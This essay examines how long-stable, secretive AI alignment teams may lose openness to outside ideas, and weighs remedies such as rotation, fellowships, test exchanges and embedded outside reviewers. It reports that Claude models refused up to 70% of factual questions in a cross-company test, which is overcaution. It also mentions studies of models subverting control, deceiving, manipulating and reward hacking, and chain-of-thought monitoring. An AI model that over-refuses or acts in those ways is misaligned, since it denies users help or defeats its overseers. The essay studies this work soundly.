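A team can become committed to an approach just by spending time on it and having a decision to defend, even if it doesn't work in secret. The clearest relevant case is encouraging. In August 2024, DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can hope to understand. The researchers then tested the autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and by July 2026 had moved most of their effort elsewhere. The wider team also dropped its policy of avoiding problems that were current priorities for Gemini.

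Shah and Farquhar describe both changes openly, and both came within two years, much faster than in the fibre team that defends its solvent for six. But sparse autoencoders could visibly fail, unlike much alignment work. In Choi and Levine's experiment, teams listened to a newcomer's suggestion more readily when their existing strategy had failed. A team can discover in months that a tool doesn't help with today's tasks, but it may take years to discover that a method of supervising superhuman AI is flawed, because it has no superhuman AI to test the method on.

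Shah and Farquhar make a similar point about alignment evaluations, which are tests for whether a model has bad intentions. They find that a project is usually either important or tractable, "but not both". An evaluation that worked on a model trying to deceive its testers would be hugely important, but seems very hard to build. Projects with quick, clear results are therefore often less important, and commitment could last longest in the most important ones.

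Poor feedback would also make any decline hard to see. The fibre laboratory's managers largely agreed in their ratings, partly because they could look at fibres, costs and schedules. Managers of alignment research can count papers or see whether a method goes into a product, but they can't easily see whether the team has made a future disaster less likely. Shah and Farquhar say it is "our impression" that their team has changed how the field regards models' written reasoning, one of its main achievements. They may well be right, but a stale team could have the same impression of itself.

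### Growing likeness

Team members can also become alike without secrecy, and in an alignment team this might not take long, because people who join to reduce the risk from advanced AI already agree about something that many other engineers dispute. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the whole company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A shared purpose can help a team persevere with work that earns no money. It could also act like strong company socialisation, which was associated with rejection of outside knowledge in Burcharth and Fosfuri's survey of Danish firms. Members might come to regard critics as people who don't care about the problem, and stop listening to them.

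Yet a shared mission could equally make people less possessive about ideas. A researcher who sincerely thinks that a failure could be catastrophic should want the best method, whoever invented it, whereas an engineer who wants credit has a reason to resist a rival's method. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how directly the outside idea threatens the team's own work, as it did for the NASA scientists whose identity rested on solving problems themselves.

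Departures can also make a team more alike. If the people who disagree most are the most likely to resign or lose their jobs, turnover leaves behind those who agree, and low group longevity would not mean that the team has fresh ideas. Recruits may not bring back differing views, because the companies hire from one another. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who moves between these companies brings different experience but may share their new colleagues' basic assumptions about how AI will develop and which dangers matter.

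Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI before 2021, have the longest common history of any group at the company. An entity formed by the seven of them holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though a separate trust chooses most of the board. They are not a project team, and Katz's results don't cover founders. Still, if long association narrows people's views, it might narrow the views of those who set the company's research priorities, even if the teams below them never stay together for long.

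### Contact limited by rule

Engineers in the fibre laboratory were free to phone a university, but Katz thought that members of long-stable teams had lost the habit. A closed team restricts outside contact from the first day, for newcomers as much as veterans, so low group longevity gives no protection. A researcher who joined last month may have fewer outside conversations than a chemist in a nine-year-old fibre team.

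Someone who avoids consulting outsiders only because a rule forbids it can still respect them, and she may know very well what she is missing. A manager could also change the rule tomorrow, but couldn't change a habit so quickly. However, a rule could turn into a habit. After several years without discussing their work with outsiders, members may stop wanting to, and a team might then stay closed even after the company relaxed its policy.

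Secrecy also limits what members can tell outsiders more than what they can learn from them. Members can still read outside papers, run published code and listen to talks, which probably helps them more than reading helped Allen's engineers. Embargoes make these sources somewhat less useful. If three companies each hold back important results for six months, each learns of the others' results six months late, and never learns of those they don't release.

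Recruits can bring some of the unpublished knowledge from their former lab, at least in the form of judgement about what tends to work, but the transfer may be slow. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind held some researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, so their knowledge would be up to a year old when they arrived.

A closed team mostly loses criticism of its own work. Outsiders can't find mistakes in experiments they haven't heard of, or suggest simpler explanations for results they haven't seen. METR (2026) provided an example of such criticism when it reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of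 risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also pointed out that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Insiders could have found these problems without METR's help, and perhaps some did. But the second is the kind that a group with shared assumptions tends to overlook, because it concerns a possibility left out of the argument rather than an error in it. Anthropic was not closed to criticism in this case.

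Restricting outside contact may hurt alignment researchers more than engineers. Allen's engineers had trouble using outside advice because they did not share a technical language with outsiders, but alignment researchers at different companies write papers together and change employers often, so they probably understand one another quickly. For the fibre laboratory's few research teams, talking with outside specialists also seemed to matter more than any other contact.

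Some alignment work, however, is moving away from pure research. DeepMind's team now works closely with the people who build Gemini, so that its methods go into the product. In Katz's terms this is closer to development, which depended more on communication with other divisions of the company than with academics. A secrecy rule that cuts a team off from universities does much less harm to this kind of work, provided that members can talk freely to the company's engineers. OpenAI's merger of safety with research could even help here, though it could also do harm if the safety staff start to share the priorities of the people they are supposed to check.

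### A faster field

Katz and Allen chose five years partly because it matched the estimated half-life of an engineer's technical knowledge around 1980. If old teams did badly because their knowledge went out of date, the cutoff for AI teams should be shorter. If the half-life in AI were two years, a team that learned nothing new would lose as much of its useful knowledge in two years as a fibre team would in five. The two-year figure is only an illustration, but the field moves fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly solved the whole test fifteen months later. A researcher who still relied on her 2024 view of what models can do would badly underestimate them.

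If the decline came instead from routines and from members growing more alike, faster technology would not make it start much sooner. People take about as long to get used to one another in an AI company as they did in a chemical company. The five-year threshold could therefore be far too late for one mechanism and about right for the others, and a manager who tracked only how long a group had been together would not know which mechanism was causing the decline.

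A fast-moving field can also keep a team's thinking fresh. Katz and Allen's project groups worked on the same product for years, but alignment researchers get a new model to study every few months and often have to retest old methods on it. If an interpretability team spent a decade refining one approach, as the urethane engineers could, the models it understood would no longer be in use.

### When AI does part of the research

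By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Anthropic published the figure that September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task got done, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

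These figures cover all of the company's AI research, not just its alignment teams, and a model graded work done by a model. Still, the laboratories Katz studied had nothing like this, and it is relevant to nearly every mechanism.

An AI system could serve as a permanent newcomer to a team. It is trained on far more outside work than any recruit has read, it has no past decisions to defend, and a new version replaces it before it can settle in. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports scores of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. With a system that has this much judgement, a team could find out that it is pursuing the wrong idea. AI also makes outside ideas quicker to try. If a model can reproduce another laboratory's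 method overnight, an engineer has a weaker case for rejecting the method on the grounds that adapting it would take three months.

But the AI works from the instructions, documents and goals that the team gives it. If the team has described the problem too narrowly, the AI may solve that narrow problem very well. Teams in the same company are also likely to use the same models, so they could all share a model's blind spots. An AI company that relies on its own model to criticise its alignment research is not getting an independent opinion, because it trained that model itself.

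Team members may also talk to each other less, even without the narrowing roles that Katz blamed for the decline. A researcher who can get an answer from Claude in a minute has less reason to ask a colleague, even in a team that is only six months old. Claude's answer may be better, but the colleague doesn't learn that she was stuck, and neither of them finds out if they disagree.

Automation could also make teams attached to an approach sooner. If people become attached because of the decisions they have made and defended, the number of decisions matters more than the number of months. A team that runs five years' worth of experiments in one year might have five years' worth of choices to justify. But if experiments take less time and effort, each choice might also be easier to abandon. We can't tell which from the fibre laboratory, because changing a process there was slow for everyone.

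### Reasons to stay closed

There are good reasons for some secrecy. If a company published exactly how it detects attempts to misuse its models, people could use the paper to evade detection. Alignment research can also reveal how to make models more capable, and a team might reasonably keep such a result from companies it trusts less. Protecting a commercial advantage is a weaker reason from the public's point of view, since a safety method does more good if competitors copy it. One review process may cover all three reasons, and an outsider who sees only that a paper is late can't tell which one applied.

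A closed team may also concentrate better because its members don't have to turn every result into a paper, answer reviewers or compete for attention at conferences. The Jussieu laboratories published more while working slightly less with outsiders. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos worked in strict secrecy and produced two designs for an atomic bomb in under three years. But its staff could see within seconds whether a bomb worked, and they finished too soon to show what secrecy does to a team after five years.

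The most interesting argument for closed teams is that they are freer from fashion, since a team that talks to everyone may end up believing what everyone believes. Shah and Farquhar say that a couple of years ago, the prevailing opinion they heard was that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, was so often unfaithful that it was useless for monitoring. Their team argued instead that on hard problems a model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer right, so the reasoning should be informative there. The industry now tentatively agrees that chain of thought is worth preserving.

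March's simulation gives some support to this argument. If the alignment field is the organisation and each team is a member, the field should end up knowing more when teams are slow to adopt its official beliefs. A closed team would hold on to an unusual idea for longer. But the simulated organisation improves only because it can learn from members who know better, and the alignment field can learn only from what teams disclose. DeepMind's team changed other researchers' opinion of chain of thought by running experiments, publishing them and writing a position paper with several other organisations. Privacy may have helped the idea survive its early unpopularity, but outsiders couldn't check it until the team published.

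## What rotation and other remedies would do in a closed alignment team

Replacing a member of a closed alignment team increases the number of people who know its secrets, because whoever leaves still remembers them. A team of eight that replaces one person a year will have shared its secrets with 16 people after eight years, or with 24 if it replaces two a year.

### What rotation costs

The risk of a leak grows more slowly than those totals, because the newest people have known the secrets for the shortest time. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person who knows the secrets has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, and that the first replacement happens at the start. Over eight years, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% for a team that never changes, 10% with one replacement a year and 13% with two. A former member who has joined a competitor may be a bigger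 risk than a current one, which this calculation ignores.

Many secrets also expire. If results stop being sensitive after two years, the only people who know sensitive ones are the eight current members and those who left in the past two years. That is 10 people at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, however long the rotation continues. A weakness in one model may stop mattering when the company retires that model, while a method for detecting misuse could stay sensitive for much longer. So a company could rotate people through work on current models more freely than through work on detecting misuse.

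Rotation is meant to disrupt routines, weaken attachment to old decisions and make members less alike. It would do much less to reduce isolation caused by a secrecy rule, because a newcomer can add only the outside knowledge she had when she joined.

To check whether rotation is working, a manager could ask newcomers in their first month, before they pick up the team's habits, to write down which of its assumptions they doubt. If the team has tested none of those doubts a year later, rotation has probably changed little besides the team's average tenure.

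### Where the newcomers come from

Bringing in someone from elsewhere in the company poses the least risk to secrecy, because she already works under its confidentiality rules and may know some of the secrets. If groups adopt better methods mainly from people they identify with, the team is also more likely to listen to her. But she has been through the same induction and uses the same models, so she may have few outside views. A security engineer who has never worked on alignment would probably bring more outside views than a researcher from a neighbouring alignment team.

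Fellowships can bring in people from more distant fields. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month safety fellowship since early 2025, and that applicants need no experience in machine learning. Successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. A newcomer can contribute something useful in four months. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which became a key component of Anthropic's protections for deployed models.

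This puts few secrets at risk because the fellows' projects are meant for publication, and more than 65% of fellows have published. For the same reason, fellows may see little of a team's closed work. OpenAI's own fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives fellows no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*). The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes the programme as keeping outside researchers "at arm's length from the company". Such fellowships may do more for the mentors, who spend months talking to someone new, than for the rest of their teams.

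Fellows at Anthropic also start from the company's ideas, because its mentors pitch the projects. More than 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time, after it had four months to see who fitted in. This is a sensible way to hire, but a team that prefers like-minded recruits could use it to find them.

A team that consults several outside groups might still keep meeting the same people. OpenAI offers its fellows desks at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. *Astra Fellowship*, a call for applicants, describes a three-to-six-month programme there, with mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has also worked there alongside some AI company staff, according to a METR disclosure quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). People who share a building understand one another easily, but they are less likely to question an assumption that everyone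 there holds.

In an exchange, two companies would lend each other a researcher for perhaps six months. The visitor would arrive with different habits and no stake in the host team's past decisions, and would go home better able to see her own team as an outsider does. An exchange could therefore do more than an internal move or a fellowship. It would also compromise secrecy the most, because the visitor returns to a competitor. The companies could limit exchanges to work that both intend to publish, but then the visitor, like a fellow, would not see the closed work.

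### Exchanging tests instead of people

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a less demanding exchange in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, according to *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but neither had to show the other an unreleased model.

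This kind of exercise can make a team question its assumptions about its own models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. A team that tests only its own models might never ask whether it has struck the right balance between refusals and false statements. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

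Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models seem to have produced fewer surprises. OpenAI says the weaknesses they revealed generally matched its existing research priorities, although a few tests covered less familiar subjects, such as whistleblowing. This agreement could mean that both companies have found the right problems or that they overlook the same ones. It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI changed because of the tests. OpenAI points to improvements in GPT-5, but it released that model before it published the findings, and it was already working on problems such as flattery.

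### Gatekeepers and permission to talk

A closed team could name one member to follow outside work and report back. This would reveal little, because only she would talk to outsiders, and she would mostly listen. Her questions may still reveal some of what the team knows. If she asks five outsiders about the same obscure failure, they will guess that her team has seen it.

The larger drawback is that a gatekeeper brings knowledge in without exposing the team's work to criticism. In the fibre laboratory, managers, if anything, gave lower ratings to research projects that had a gatekeeper, so an alignment team doing research shouldn't let one person's contacts replace everyone else's. A manager could check whether the gatekeeper's reports lead to any experiments. If none do in a year, the team may be ignoring her.

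Some researchers may avoid outsiders because they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. The company could give them a list of subjects they may discuss without asking permission. The list would release only what the company had already decided to allow and, unlike rotation, would address the isolation itself. The company would know the list had worked if researchers started having conversations they had wrongly thought were forbidden.

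A closed team can hide where an idea came from without revealing its own work to outsiders, and some R&D managers already hide sources. An AI model running inside the company could rewrite outside proposals and the team's own in the same style, without names, and members could rank them before learning the sources. If they ranked the outside ideas lower after learning the sources, prejudice would be a likely reason. This would help only with bias, and in a small field people may recognise a rival's method anyway.

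### Outside reviewers with access

Some companies now let outside reviewers see part of their closed work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it shows evaluators safety information that it can't publish because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. A team of eight that replaced one member a year would take six years to bring in as many new people.

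METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

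Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. This is a serious problem for the public, who have to trust METR's judgement. It matters less when the assessment is used as a remedy for a closed team, because the company can still see any criticism redacted from the public report. But other outsiders can't check whether METR misread the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

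The terms Anthropic announced in October are stricter on the company. According to Сизов, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A company can also influence a review by deciding what it covers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have come closer to examining the company's research priorities than any other part of the assessment. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, and too dependent on its permission,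 to be a meaningful check.

Even so, METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. These reviews assess what models can do and how dangerous they are, so a team could pass every one of them while spending years on a method that will never work.

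OpenAI's plans come somewhat closer to judging a team's work. OpenAI announced pilots with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Two of the groups will mainly look for model misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert control and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for failures that existing tests may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

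Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Contract work is a weakness in an auditor, but it could help a closed team because its members would work with outside specialists on a shared problem.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to a review of an alignment team's product. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task), and could find that a test misses what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides on any further access they request. Transluce can't publish results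 on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would be especially awkward in a review of research direction, because conversations would be the main evidence of why a team chose one approach over another.

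A company could keep such a review private. Reviewers could ask which projects the team should stop and what result would persuade it to drop its main approach. If the team wrote down its plans beforehand, the company could later check whether the review had changed any of them. With two new reviewers every year, 24 people would know the secrets after eight years, the same number as if the team replaced two members a year. Inviting the same two reviewers each time would keep the total at ten, but they would gradually come to defend their own earlier advice.

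### Signs a team could track

Group longevity is the easiest sign to calculate and the easiest to improve without changing anything. If eight people have worked together for six years, counting two fellows who arrived two months ago lowers the average to 4.8 years, below Katz and Allen's threshold, although every veteran is still there. A team could leave short-term visitors out of the average. It could also record where its recruits worked before, since a team with a low average can still consist of people from the same two companies.

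Counting each member's weekly technical conversations with outsiders would show whether members were losing contact. The fibre laboratory's figures don't provide a clear target, because it is uncertain whether they were weekly or monthly. The count could rise because a team was in trouble and looking for help, or because reviewers had moved into the office next door. It could fall because people stopped recording conversations that they feared might break a rule. Recording whether the outsider knew enough about the team's work to object to it would also be useful, since one conversation in which somebody finds a researcher's mistake may be worth more than twenty in which she only listens.

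If the team kept a list of outside ideas it had tried and rejected, with reasons, members would find it harder to dismiss an idea unread. But a team can choose weak ideas to reject, or give a good one a half-hearted test, which now takes little effort with an AI model. It can also come up with its reasons after the test, which members could guard against by writing down beforehand what result would persuade them to adopt the idea. They should keep the same records for their own ideas, or nobody will be able to tell whether they hold outside ideas to a higher standard.

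Blind ratings come closest to measuring whether the work is still good. Raters would score the team's work, mixed with some from other teams, without knowing who did each piece or when. But the few people allowed to see a closed team's work may recognise it at once, and they may also share the team's assumptions.

A small team would also have to wait a while to detect a decline in its work. Suppose its quality fell by as much as the gap between middle-aged and long-stable teams in the fibre laboratory, and its pieces of work varied as much as those teams' ratings did. The team would need about 15 rated pieces from before the fall and 15 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

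Asking members how open they are would be quicker, but their answers may be unreliable. When METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey about AI use, it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Members of a closed team may find it even harder to judge their own openness, because they don't know which outside ideas they have missed.
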